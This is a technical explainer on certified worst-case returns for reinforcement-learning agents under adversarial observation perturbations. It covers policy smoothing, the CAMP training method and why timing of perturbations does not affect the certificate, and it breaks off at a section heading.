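# Why reinforcement-learning agents score higher under attack than their certified worst-case returns, and what the timing of perturbations explains

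## Certified return, return under attack, and the gap between them

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward, and small changes to what it observes can make it act badly. Some researchers prove a certificate, which is a lower bound on the agent's average score when an adversary can change its observations within a stated limit. Others build an attack, run it many times and record the average score. The measured score is usually well above the certified one. The gap could come from a cautious proof or a weak attack, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone.

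### The agent and what it observes

OpenAI's *Part 1*, a beginners' guide to the field, describes a loop in which the agent receives a full or partial observation of the state of the world at every step and picks an action. It also receives a reward, a number measuring how good the current state is. One full run of the loop is an episode, and the return is the total reward the agent collects during it.

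CartPole, a standard test problem, is a convenient example because its return is easy to interpret. A cart carries a pole on a hinge, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Under the rules in *Cart Pole*, the Farama Foundation's software documentation page, every step earns one point. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays too far from the centre, or, in the older version of the problem, after 200 steps. The return is therefore the number of steps the agent survives, at most 200 in that version. The starting state is slightly random, so the same agent can score differently from one episode to the next.

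A policy is the rule by which the agent turns an observation into an action. In deep Q-learning, the usual method for CartPole in this literature, a neural network estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. The difference between the two Q-values in CartPole shows how much the choice of action matters at that step. With the pole upright and the cart in the middle, the network might estimate 150 for a push to the left and 149 for a push to the right. With the pole at 11 degrees and tipping, it might estimate 90 for one push and 2 for the other. An adversary who flips the agent's choice would barely shorten the episode in the first situation, but would cut off most of what remains of it in the second.

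The adversary changes what the agent observes, not the cart itself. At step t the true state is s_t, the adversary adds a perturbation δ_t, and the agent chooses its action from s_t + δ_t. The next state and the reward still depend on the true state s_t and that action. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) uses this set-up, as does nearly all earlier work on certified returns. In practice, an attacker might alter a robot arm's sensor readings, making the arm move wrongly even though the attacker has not moved its joints.

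### Budgets for an episode and for a step

Against an adversary who may replace the observation altogether, hardly any agent could hold out, so a certificate needs a limit on the perturbations. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, set one for the episode as a whole. Measure each perturbation by its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The episode budget B then requires

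‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖² ≤ B²,

where T is the number of steps. The adversary may divide the budget over the steps in any way, and may let each perturbation depend on everything that has happened in the episode so far.

Because the adversary's limit is on the sum of squared perturbations, it can perturb more steps if each perturbation is small. Twelve degrees is about 0.21 radians, so a perturbation of 0.2 to the angle alone makes an upright pole look as if it were about to fall. With B = 1, the adversary can do this on 25 steps, since 25 × 0.2² = 1. It could instead make perturbations half as large on 100 steps, perturbations of about 0.07 on all 200, or a single perturbation of size 1.

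A per-step budget ε instead limits each perturbation separately. *CROP* (Wu et al., 2021), a set of methods for certifying both single actions and whole returns, uses this kind of budget. Over H steps, perturbations of size ε add up to an episode total of at most ε√H, so a per-step budget of 0.1 in a 200-step episode fits inside an episode budget of about 1.4. But an adversary with an episode budget of 1.4 could use all of it in one step, at fourteen times the per-step limit. Returns reported under the two kinds of budget are therefore not directly comparable. Only an episode budget makes the adversary choose when to attack, because unused per-step budget does not carry over to later steps.

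### Three numbers in a fixed order

This section compares three numbers for a single agent, environment and episode budget B. In work on certificates, the agent normally follows a smoothed policy, adding fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before acting on it. The certificate's proof depends on this noise. J(A) is the agent's expected return when adversary A perturbs its observations.

The true worst case is the lowest value of J(A) over all adversaries within the budget. Computing it is rarely feasible, because an adversary here is a rule for reacting to whatever happens in the episode, and there are far too many such rules to try them all.

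The certified return is a number R together with a proof that J(A) ≥ R for every adversary A within the budget. This includes the worst adversary, so R cannot exceed the true worst-case return.

The attack return is the average score under one particular attack, and so an estimate of J(A) for one particular A. A single member of a set cannot lie below the set's minimum, so the true worst case cannot exceed J(A). Hence

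certified return ≤ true worst case ≤ attack return.

The same ordering appears in image classification, with accuracy in place of return. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses it to check the mathematics and the code. Accuracy under a strong standard attack must be higher than certified accuracy, and it was at every budget in the paper.

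Sampling error slightly affects both the certified return and the return under attack. Kumar and colleagues compute a certificate from 10,000 episodes without an attack, and it holds with 95 per cent confidence. They average most attack returns over 1,000 episodes. A CartPole return lies between 0 and 200, so its standard deviation is at most 100 and the standard error of such an average is at most about 3 points. An attack return one point below the certificate could therefore be due to sampling error, but one 30 points below would mean that there is an error in the proof, the code or the comparison.

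The easiest mistake in comparing certified return with return under attack is to take the two scores from different agents. Kumar and colleagues report that their attack pushed unsmoothed CartPole and Pong agents below the certified return of the smoothed ones. This doesn't contradict the certificate, which covers only the smoothed agents. A subtler case is *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way of training agents for higher certified returns. Its certificates apply to agents with smoothing noise, but the pseudocode for its attack has no step that adds this noise before the agent acts. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, part of the gap between the two sets of scores comes from the noise itself, which can lower an agent's score even without an attack.

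The true worst-case return, the certified return and the return under attack are all averages over the starting state, the smoothing noise and, in some games, the environment's own randomness, but they treat the adversary differently. The true worst case is the lowest of the average returns computed separately for each possible adversary. The certificate is a lower bound on that minimum and does not identify the adversary that attains it. The return under attack is measured against one adversary, or at most a handful. Kumar and colleagues, for example, run their attack at several settings and show the most damaging. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) makes the same distinction for classifiers, between a guarantee against every norm-bounded adversary and a measurement against a fixed set of attacks.

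An attack also involves a minimisation, but a narrower one. At each step, the attack of Wang and colleagues searches for a perturbation that leads the agent to the action with the lowest Q-value. By the network's estimates, this is the most harmful action at that step. It may not be part of the most harmful plan for the whole episode, because budget used at this step is unavailable later.

A certified worst-case return is a lower bound on an agent's expected return under the worst adversary, so individual episodes can score below it. Suppose an agent earns one point per step and, under that adversary, falls after 20 steps in half of its episodes and lasts all 200 in the other half. Its expected return is 110, so a certified return of 80 is valid even though half of the episodes score only 20. Readers who care about this spread need another kind of bound. Li and colleagues, for instance, certify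 a utility that penalizes variable returns.

### Slack and shortfall

Since the true worst case lies between the other two numbers, it cuts the gap in two:

attack return − certified return = (true worst case − certified return) + (attack return − true worst case).

The first bracket is the certificate slack, the amount by which the certified return falls below the agent's true worst-case return. It includes the certificate's margin for sampling error. The second bracket is the attack shortfall, the extra damage that the best possible adversary would have done. Apart from sampling error, neither can be negative.

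A hypothetical CartPole agent has a certified return of 80 and scores 170 under attack, a gap of 90 points. The split between slack and shortfall matters, but it can't be calculated from these two numbers. If the true worst case is 110, the slack is 30 and the shortfall is 60, so a stronger attack could lower the score by up to 60 more points. If the true worst case is 160, the slack is 80 and the shortfall is only 10, so the agent is much safer than its certificate suggests.

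A stronger attack or a better proof narrows the range in which the true worst case can lie. If a new attack brings the agent down to 140, the true worst case cannot be 160, and the shortfall of the old attack was at least 30. If a better proof raises the certificate from 80 to 100, the old slack was at least 20. A new attack that does no better than the old one doesn't settle the true worst case, because a stronger attack may exist. An attack cannot confirm a certificate either. Wu and colleagues describe theirs as only a demonstration, because the guarantee holds whichever attack is used.

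Sometimes there is no gap between certified return and attack return, so slack and shortfall are both zero. For one of the bounds in *CROP*, the two returns coincide over a wide range of per-step budgets. In image classification, *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) identifies and corrects three faults that make gradient-based attacks look weaker than they should. On models with tight verified bounds, the corrections changed accuracy under attack by between 0.58 and 1.61 percentage points, and in one case nearly closed the gap, bringing accuracy within 0.46 points of the verified bound. Part of the original gap was therefore shortfall.

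### The explanation by Wang and colleagues

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues found that agents scored higher under attack than their certified returns, as is usual, and they give two reasons. First, certified returns describe the worst case, so they are lower bounds on the average returns under attack. Second, the attacks start using up the perturbation budget at the first time step, whereas a strategic adversary would save it for the steps where perturbations reduce the agent's reward most.

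The first reason, that the certificate is a lower bound, is correct but explains only the direction of the gap. A lower bound can be 2 points below the true value or 150. Zero, for example, is a valid lower bound on any CartPole return, but that doesn't explain why it is 170 points below the measured score. Explaining the size of the gap requires knowing how far the certified bound is below this agent's true worst-case return, which depends on what the proof assumes about agents and environments in general.

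The second reason does bear on the size of the gap, but only through the attack return. How an attack uses its budget does not affect the certificate, which does not depend on any attack being run. Bad timing can therefore explain some or all of the attack's shortfall, but none of the certificate's slack. The shortfall may also have other causes. The search for a perturbation may miss one that exists, or the network's Q-values may be wrong about which action is harmful. Wang and colleagues do not estimate how much each contributes.

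There is some reason to doubt that timing explains the whole gap. Kumar and colleagues' attack saves budget by skipping steps where the network's estimated loss is small, but their smoothed agents still scored well above the certified return. They wrote that they could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak.

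## How policy smoothing certifies a lower bound

Kumar and colleagues based policy smoothing on a certificate for image classifiers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and take the label the classifier assigns most often. From that label's share of the copies, they compute how large a perturbation must be before it could change the result. An episode is harder to certify than an image because the adversary can see how the agent reacts to the noise at one step before choosing the perturbation for the next. Kumar and colleagues proved that the same kind of formula holds for episodes, with the episode budget B in place of the size of a single perturbation.

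### From noisy episodes to a certificate

Policy smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each entry of the observation. A smoothed agent draws this noise once per step and runs as fast as an ordinary agent, whereas a smoothed classifier is slow because it has to average over many noisy copies of its input. Kumar and colleagues also add the noise during training so that the agent learns to act on noisy observations.

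They then run the trained agent for 10,000 episodes with the noise but without an attack, and record the returns. A CartPole episode took at most 0.2 seconds on their graphics card, so all 10,000 take about half an hour. A full game of Pong took around 4 seconds, so 10,000 games take about half a day.

The researchers then calculate the bound from the 10,000 returns. For each score x, they find the fraction of episodes with a return of at least x. They lower every fraction to allow for the limited sample, lower it again to allow for the adversary, and add up the results to get a lower bound on the expected return. The calculation doesn't use the network's weights or the rules of the game, so two agents with the same distribution of returns under noise get the same certificate, even if one is much easier to attack.

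### The allowance for the adversary

Take any yes-or-no outcome of an episode, such as winning a round of Pong or lasting 150 steps in CartPole. If the outcome has probability at least p with the noise and no attack, then under every adversary with episode budget B it has probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The formula converts p to a number of standard deviations, subtracts B/σ, and converts the result back to a probability. The proof reduces every adversary to one that uses the whole budget on the first observation.

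Suppose the agent wins 99 per cent of its rounds without an attack. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With a budget of B = σ this drops to 1.33, and the certified probability of winning is about 0.91. With B = 2σ it drops to 0.33, and the certified probability is 0.63. With B = 3σ it drops to −0.67, and the certified probability is 0.25. The certified probability therefore falls by 8 percentage points for the first σ of budget, 28 for the second and 38 for the third.

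The bound depends on B and σ only through their ratio. A budget of 0.4 with noise of 0.2 gives the same bound as a budget of 2 with noise of 1, if the agent wins equally often without an attack.

### From probabilities to an expected return

For a return R that is never negative, the expected value is the area under the curve of P(R ≥ x):

E[R] = ∫₀^∞ P(R ≥ x) dx.

In CartPole, where the return is the number of steps survived, this just adds up the probabilities of surviving 1 step, 2 steps and so on up to 200. A lower bound on each of these probabilities gives a lower bound on their sum. Write p(x) for the probability, lowered for sampling error, that the return without an attack is at least x. Then

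certified return = ∫₀^∞ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − B/σ) dx.

Wang and colleagues write the integral as a sum over the recorded returns, sorted from lowest to highest, because the observed fractions change only at those values. If returns can be negative, the calculation starts from the lowest possible return instead of zero.

A hypothetical CartPole agent, under noise, lasts all 200 steps in 90 per cent of its episodes and falls after 50 steps in the others, so its expected return is 185. If we ignore sampling error, the agent completes each of the first 50 steps with probability 1, which the formula leaves unchanged. It completes each of the other 150 steps with probability 0.9, which the formula reduces to 0.61 at B = σ and to 0.24 at B = 2σ. The certified return is therefore 50 + 150 × 0.61, or about 142, at B = σ and about 85 at B = 2σ.

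The technique comes from *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020), which used it to certify a classifier's confidence in its answer. The paper explains why using the whole distribution of scores can give a higher bound than using only the average. If the confidence score is 0.55 for every noisy copy of an image, shifting the noise cannot change the average, so the bound stays at 0.55. A bound based only on the average has to allow for a classifier that scores 1 on 55 per cent of the copies and 0 on the rest, so at B = σ it would fall to 0.19.

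### What sampling error costs

An agent that wins all 10,000 of 10,000 rounds might still lose occasionally, so the certificate needs a lower bound on the agent's true probability of winning. Kumar and colleagues use two methods to compute this bound, and the results differ considerably.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how much the observed fractions can differ from the true probabilities. With m episodes and confidence 1 − α, the error is at most √(ln(2/α)/(2m)) for all scores x at once. For 10,000 episodes and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 0.0136, so the agent with a perfect record has p ≥ 0.986.

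The Clopper–Pearson interval bounds one probability at a time, using the exact probability of each possible number of wins. An agent that wins each round with probability p wins all n rounds with probability pⁿ. When an agent has won all n rounds, the lower bound is therefore the p at which pⁿ = α, which is α^(1/n), the form used in *UniCR* (2022). With α = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.9997.

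The two bounds differ by just over one percentage point before the allowance for the adversary. Afterwards they are far apart:

| Budget | Certified win probability, DKW | Certified win probability, Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.986 | 0.9997 |
| σ | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 2σ | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 3σ | 0.21 | 0.67 |

Every figure in the table holds with 95 per cent confidence. The DKW column uses the two-sided inequality, as Kumar and colleagues do, while the Clopper–Pearson column is one-sided. This difference hardly affects the comparison. The DKW figure at 2σ rises only from 0.58 to 0.60 with the one-sided inequality, which *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) applies to another problem.

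The error grows because Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 1. A probability of 0.986 corresponds to 2.21 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.9997 to 3.43. The allowance for the adversary multiplies a small error in p by about exp(zB/σ − B²/2σ²), where z = Φ⁻¹(p). This factor increases with p, so sampling error affects the bound most for the best agents. At B = 2σ, the factor is 14 for an agent that wins 99 per cent of the time and 1.8 for one that wins 90 per cent.

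The bound from the DKW inequality rises slowly with more episodes. After 100,000 wins in 100,000 episodes, the inequality certifies about 0.735 at B = 2σ, well below the 0.92 that Clopper–Pearson gives after 10,000.

The DKW inequality is convenient when returns take many values, because it covers the whole distribution at once. For CartPole, Kumar and colleagues instead compute 200 separate Clopper–Pearson bounds, one for the probability of surviving to each step. They raise the confidence of each to 99.975 per cent so that all 200 hold with 95 per cent confidence. For an agent that survived every step of all 10,000 episodes, these bounds would certify a return of about 175 at B = 2σ, compared with 117 from the DKW inequality.

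Allowing for sampling error also lowers the certified return of the agent that falls after 50 steps in a tenth of its episodes. At B = 2σ, its certified return drops from 85 to 61 with the DKW inequality and to 76 with the 200 separate bounds. Most of the reduction from the DKW inequality comes from the first 50 steps, even though the agent survived them in every episode. Kumar and colleagues found the separate bounds only slightly better on their own CartPole agents.

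All of this loss is certificate slack. Wang and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson bounds for CartPole and one-round Pong, and the DKW inequality for Highway (a driving simulation) and the Atari games Freeway and Bank Heist. In the last three environments, some of the gap between certified return and return under attack probably comes from the looser DKW bound, but they do not report how much.

Researchers working on image classifiers have the same problem. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) estimates that certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9 per cent confidence takes about 100,000 samples for one image. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, shows that even the Clopper–Pearson interval is wider than necessary, and that a randomized version gives strictly stronger certificates. Delattre, Caillon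 and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, narrowed the gap between certified and measured accuracy with less conservative intervals, but they also changed the bound, so the improvement isn't purely statistical.

### How much noise to add

More noise makes B/σ smaller, so the bound declines more slowly as the budget grows. It also makes the agent worse at its task, which lowers the bound at zero budget. The table shows three hypothetical agents, each trained for a different amount of noise, and ignores sampling error.

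| σ | Win probability without attack | Certified at B = 0.1 | Certified at B = 0.4 | Certified at B = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

The best σ increases with the budget. Choosing the best σ for each budget gives guarantees of 0.97 at B = 0.1 and 0.44 at B = 0.8, but no single agent has both.

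How much noise lowers an agent's return depends on the task and on how the agent was trained. In CartPole, noise of σ = 0.2 is almost as large as the angle at which the episode ends, so a single noisy reading gives little information about that angle. Kumar and colleagues' main CartPole agent receives the last five observations together, so it may be able to average out some of the noise.

Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, measured how much smoothing noise lowers scores when there is no attack. On three Atari games, scaled so that an ordinary deep Q-learning agent without noise scores 1, the noise reduced that agent's score to 0.42. The scores of three agents that other researchers had trained to resist attacks fell from 0.87–0.95 to 0.25–0.35. These agents were exposed to the noise only during testing, so the figures probably overstate the loss for agents trained with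 it, like those of Kumar and colleagues. On two simulated walking tasks the loss was much smaller, with an ordinary agent's score falling from 0.87 to 0.78.

Much of this loss is avoidable. Sun and colleagues trained a second network to remove the noise from each observation before it reaches the agent. The ordinary Atari agent then scored 0.99 with the noise. Such a denoiser counts as part of the policy, so the certificate still applies.

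Some designers deploy policies without smoothing noise because the noise lowers performance too much. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing with σ = 0.10 cut the success rate without an attack to about 65 per cent for every policy compared. The researchers used the certificate to check the trained policy but deployed the policy without noise, and the certificate does not cover the noise-free version.

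Choosing σ is harder for long episodes, because the agent adds noise of size σ to every observation, but σ has to grow with the budget for the whole episode. Perturbations of 0.1 at each of 200 steps require an episode budget B of about 1.4. Keeping B/σ at 2 then requires noise of size 0.7 in every entry of every observation, seven times the perturbation at each step. With 800 steps, the noise would have to be 1.4.

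### Training for a higher certificate

When σ is fixed, the certificate depends only on the agent's returns under noise, so a training method can raise it only by improving those returns. Wang and colleagues' CAMP ("certified-radius-maximizing policy") does this by making the agent's choices harder to change.

The idea starts from a single step. Rescale the Q-values so that they lie between 0 and 1, average them over the noise, and call the best q₁ and the second best q₂. Wang and colleagues show that a perturbation at that step cannot change the best action if its size is at most

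(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

With q₁ = 0.6 and q₂ = 0.4, this radius is about 0.25σ, while with 0.9 and 0.1 it is about 1.28σ. A wider gap between the two best Q-values therefore protects the action against a larger perturbation. It also protects the action against the smoothing noise, and the certificate measures this protection.

CAMP adds a penalty to the training objective whenever the gap between the two highest Q-values is smaller than a target, which is the spread between the highest and lowest Q-values in the current training batch. Wang and colleagues found that adding this penalty directly to ordinary Q-learning inflated the Q-values and made training unstable, so they train two networks. A reference network learns Q-values in the usual way. A primary network, which becomes the agent, learns to choose the same actions while the penalty pushes its two highest values apart. The primary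 network's outputs are good for ranking actions but are no longer trained to estimate returns.

The certificate for a CAMP agent comes from the same procedure as before, with 10,000 noisy episodes. Wang and colleagues compared CAMP with two baselines: agents trained on noisy observations in the ordinary way, and agents with noise in the network's weights (NoisyNet). The largest gain came in CartPole with five observations at a time and σ = 0.4, where CAMP doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. CAMP also raised certified returns in CartPole at the other noise levels, though by less, and improved them greatly in Highway at every noise level. In the three Atari games, the gains were smaller and appeared mainly over part of the range of budgets.

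It is less clear that the wider difference in Q-values produced these gains. As evidence, Wang and colleagues report the smallest difference that each CartPole agent showed during 10,000 games. It was zero for both baselines and usually positive for CAMP, but never more than about 0.0002. A difference that small would hardly stop an attacker from flipping the action, and the typical difference would have been more informative. They also varied the weight of the penalty from 0.5 to 16, and the certified return mostly stayed the same. They did not test a weight of zero, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of learning from a reference network.

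CAMP roughly doubles the training time in most of the environments, for example from 7 to 14 hours on one GPU in Highway. It works only when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions.

Li and colleagues tried to raise certified returns another way, by training agents to avoid variable returns as well as low ones. In CartPole and in Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, these cautious agents generally had higher certified bounds than agents trained for the average alone, especially at large budgets. Too much caution lowered the bounds again. Li and colleagues use a different bound, but the integral for policy smoothing also gives steadier agents higher certified returns. Ignoring sampling error, an agent that always lasts 110 steps has a certified return of 110 at any budget. One that lasts 20 steps in half of its episodes and 200 in the others has the same average, but its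 certified return at B = σ is only 49.

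## The worst case the certificate assumes

The formula Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) uses neither the agent's network nor the rules of the game, so it must hold for every agent and environment that could have produced the same results without an attack. The most fragile of them determines how low the bound has to be. Kumar and colleagues' proof shows that in this most fragile case, a single reading at the start of the episode decides the whole return. Few of the agents researchers test behave this way.

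### The proof for a single image

Smoothing noise turns an image into a cloud of possible images, a Gaussian centred on the original. A perturbation moves the cloud's centre without changing its shape. We know only that the classifier gives the right label on a share p of the original cloud. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* finds the worst such classifier with an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about telling two probability distributions apart. Each point has one probability density under the shifted cloud and another under the original. The worst classifier makes its mistakes where the ratio of the first to the second is highest, because the perturbation makes those points more common.

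With two Gaussians of the same shape, the ratio rises steadily in the direction of the perturbation, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation and is always right on one side and always wrong on the other. If p is 0.9, the boundary lies 1.28σ from the image. A perturbation of size σ moves the centre of the cloud to within 0.28σ of the boundary, so the classifier is right on only 61 per cent of the cloud. In general, the remaining distance is Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations, and applying Φ to it gives the formula.

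### An adversary that reacts

If the adversary fixes every perturbation before the episode starts, we can treat the noise from all the steps as noise on one long image, because the perturbations shift the noise distribution without changing its shape. But an adversary can also watch the agent during the episode. The agent's first action depends on the noisy observation, so it carries information about the noise, which the adversary can use when choosing the second perturbation.

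Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step episode. Suppose each observation is a single number, and the adversary raises the second observation by some amount if the first noise was positive and lowers it by the same amount if it was negative. On a plot with the first noise on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, the right half of the round cloud moves up and the left half moves down. The cloud is no longer a shifted copy of the original, so the argument for a flat boundary fails.

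A certificate that excluded such adversaries would be easier to prove, but it would exclude strategic allocation of the budget. An adversary who waits until the pole is leaning before using any budget is reacting to the episode so far, including the noise that helped tip the pole. Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, a later method for certifying returns, criticise *CROP* for covering only adversaries that do not adapt.

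### From any adversary to a single perturbation

Kumar and colleagues repaired the proof with what they call an adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma. They start from an arbitrary adversary and simplify it in stages. At each stage, the lowest success probability the proof must allow for falls or stays the same, so a bound that holds for the simplest adversary holds for every adversary.

The argument first removes any randomness from the adversary. Suppose the adversary tosses a coin at some step to decide whether to attack. Given the history so far, one result of the toss is at least as bad for the agent as the average of the two, so an adversary that always acts on that result does at least as much damage. Repeating this at every step produces a deterministic adversary, whose perturbations are determined by the history of the episode. An attacker therefore gains nothing in expectation by choosing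 when to attack at random.

The deterministic adversary may have budget left at the end, so the proof enlarges its last perturbation until the total size is exactly B. In the worst case, moving the cloud further towards the boundary can only hurt the agent, though a particular agent might cope better with a huge perturbation than with a moderate one.

The last stage of the proof merges the perturbations, working backwards from the end of the episode. It starts with the final two and holds fixed everything that happened before the agent received the earlier one. The final perturbation uses up the remaining budget, so its size is known, but its direction may still depend on the noise at the earlier step. The proof therefore rotates it to point along the first coordinate of the observation, which doesn't change the worst case because the Gaussian noise is the same in all directions. Both perturbations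 are now fixed, so the noise over the two steps forms an ordinary shifted Gaussian, as it does for an image.

For such a Gaussian, the worst success probability depends only on how far the centre has moved. If the two perturbations have sizes a and b, the centre moves by √(a² + b²). A single perturbation of that size at the earlier step, with none at the later step, gives the same worst probability. For example, perturbations of 0.3 and 0.4 merge into one of 0.5. Merging repeatedly back to the start of the episode leaves a single perturbation of size B.

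Kumar and colleagues call the result the structured adversary, which adds B to the first coordinate of the first observation and does nothing for the rest of the episode. Since its only perturbation is fixed in advance, the image proof applies to it and gives Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

In CartPole, the structured adversary would falsify the first reading of the cart's position and then leave the agent alone. Kumar and colleagues do not call this the strongest attack on any given agent. An ordinary CartPole agent would probably make one or two wrong pushes and recover. Their main agent takes the last five observations as input, so the false reading would stay in its input for five steps of an episode that can last 200. The proof requires only that no adversary can reduce any agent's return below what the worst agent gets against the structured adversary.

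### Why the timing drops out

A short calculation shows directly why the bound depends only on the total size of the perturbations. Let η_t be everything added to the observation at step t, which is the smoothing noise plus, in an attacked episode, the perturbation δ_t. To tell attacked episodes from unattacked ones, the best statistic is the sum

S = δ₁·η₁ + δ₂·η₂ + … + δ_T·η_T,

where δ_t is the perturbation that the adversary's rule prescribes given the episode so far. The environment's own behaviour adds no information, because it responds to a given action in the same way whether or not there is an attack.

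If the adversary always uses its whole budget, S follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation Bσ. Its mean is 0 without an attack and ‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖² = B² under attack. The means are therefore B²/(Bσ) = B/σ standard deviations apart, however the adversary divides its budget or reacts. The worst agent succeeds exactly when S is below some threshold. An attack lowers its success probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

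The formula therefore gives the same bound for a single perturbation of size 1 at the first step as for 25 perturbations of 0.2 saved for moments when the pole is leaning. *CROP* uses the same formula to bound percentiles of the return, but replaces B with ε√H, the largest total that a per-step budget of ε allows over H steps. The bound is therefore the same for an adversary who must spread its perturbations evenly as for one who can put the same total into a single step.

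If a rule forces the adversary to spread its budget, fewer attacks are possible, so the agent's true worst-case return may rise. If it does, the certified return does not rise with it, so the certificate slack grows. An attacker that times its perturbations better reduces only the attack shortfall.

The attacks differ from the worst case that sets the bound in how much the first observation matters. It decides the whole return in the proof's worst case, but usually has little influence on a real agent's return. Wang and colleagues explain the gap by contrasting the worst case with attacks that use up the budget from the first step on. Early use of the budget doesn't distinguish the two, however, because the structured adversary in the proof uses its whole budget at the first step.

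The bound does not depend on the timing of perturbations because it uses the ℓ2 norm, which suits Gaussian noise. If the budget instead limited the sum of the perturbations' sizes, one perturbation of size 1 and 25 of size 0.04 would both use up a budget of 1, but the 25 together would have an ℓ2 norm of only 0.2. Spreading the budget would then make the adversary much weaker under Gaussian noise, and a bound could take this into account.

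Research on privacy has a closely related result. *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) considers an analyst who asks a series of questions about a sensitive data set and receives answers with noise added to protect the people in it. Each question uses some of a privacy budget, which measures how well the answers distinguish two data sets that differ in one person's record. The squares of these amounts add up, like the squared perturbations in an episode. The paper proves that the same limit on the sum protects the data even if the analyst chooses each amount after seeing the earlier answers.

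### Games in which the bound is exact

Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game with two actions in which the agent does exactly as badly as the formula allows. The first action earns the reward and the second earns nothing. The agent takes the first action if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is at or below a threshold, and otherwise takes the second.

Suppose the threshold is 1.28σ above the true value. Without an attack, the agent wins 90 per cent of its games. An adversary can reduce this to 61 per cent by adding σ to the first coordinate, or to 24 per cent by adding 2σ. These are the certified values for p = 0.9, so the certificate is tight apart from sampling error, and no other perturbation of the same size does more damage.

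The same construction works for returns with more than two values. Suppose the first action gives a return of 200 and the second gives 50. Without an attack, this agent has the same distribution of returns as the CartPole agent that falls after 50 steps in a tenth of its episodes and otherwise lasts all 200. At B = σ, its expected return under the worst attack is about 142, which is also the certified return of the CartPole agent. A certificate based only on the returns must give both agents the same bound, so that bound cannot be higher than about 142 and still be valid.

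The bound can also be exact when an adversary must spread its budget over many steps to reach it. In a hypothetical game of 100 steps, the true observation is always 0. The agent passes each noisy reading to the environment, which adds them up, and the agent wins if the total is at most 12.8σ. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of 10σ, so the agent wins 90 per cent of its games without an attack. With B = σ, an adversary can add 0.1σ to every reading, which raises the total by 10σ and lowers the win rate to 61 per cent. If it instead adds σ to a single reading, the total rises by only σ and the agent still wins 88 per cent of its games.

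Uniform allocation is therefore the best attack in this game and does as much damage as the formula allows. Even if adversaries had to divide their budget equally across all steps, no formula based only on p, B and σ could offer a better guarantee, because this game would be a counterexample. In a 100-step game decided entirely by the first reading, a concentrated attack does more damage than a uniform one. A single perturbation of σ at the first step cuts the win rate to 61 per cent, while a uniform attack perturbs the first reading by only 0.1σ and leaves the win rate at 88 per cent. How much timing matters to an attack depends on the agent and the environment.

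### What "tight" means

Kumar and colleagues call their certificates tight, or "best possible unless restrictive assumptions about the RL game are made". Tight here means that the bound equals the worst outcome over all agents and environments that reach a given return with the same probability when nobody attacks. The one-step game attains the bound, so raising it requires knowing more about the agent or environment. The bound may still be well below the true worst case of the particular agent tested.

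The word has the same meaning in the earlier proof for images. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* shows that for any perturbation larger than the certified radius, some classifier with the same label probabilities would change its prediction, but that may not be the classifier in use. If the boundary of the classifier in use is flat, the certified radius equals the true radius. A neural network's boundary is usually curved, so the true radius may be larger.

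Wang and colleagues also call the certificates from policy smoothing tight, and then report returns under attack well above them. The two statements are compatible, but *CROP* often uses "tight" to mean that an agent's certified return is close to its measured return under attack. By that standard, the certificates of Kumar and colleagues' smoothed agents are not tight.

Tightness also limits what a better formula could achieve. Mu and colleagues compute their bound by solving an optimisation problem over the noisy returns, a method that Li and colleagues build on. Mu and colleagues report higher certified returns than policy smoothing at large budgets, especially in the Atari game Freeway. They argue that policy smoothing loses information because it divides the range of returns at a number of thresholds. But a threshold at every recorded return preserves the whole distribution, and a one-step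 game of the kind described above then attains the resulting bound. A valid certificate based on the same distribution can therefore gain only from finer thresholds or a smaller allowance for sampling error, not from a less pessimistic worst case. Mu and colleagues keep the structured adversary in their own analysis.

### An agent that ignores its observations

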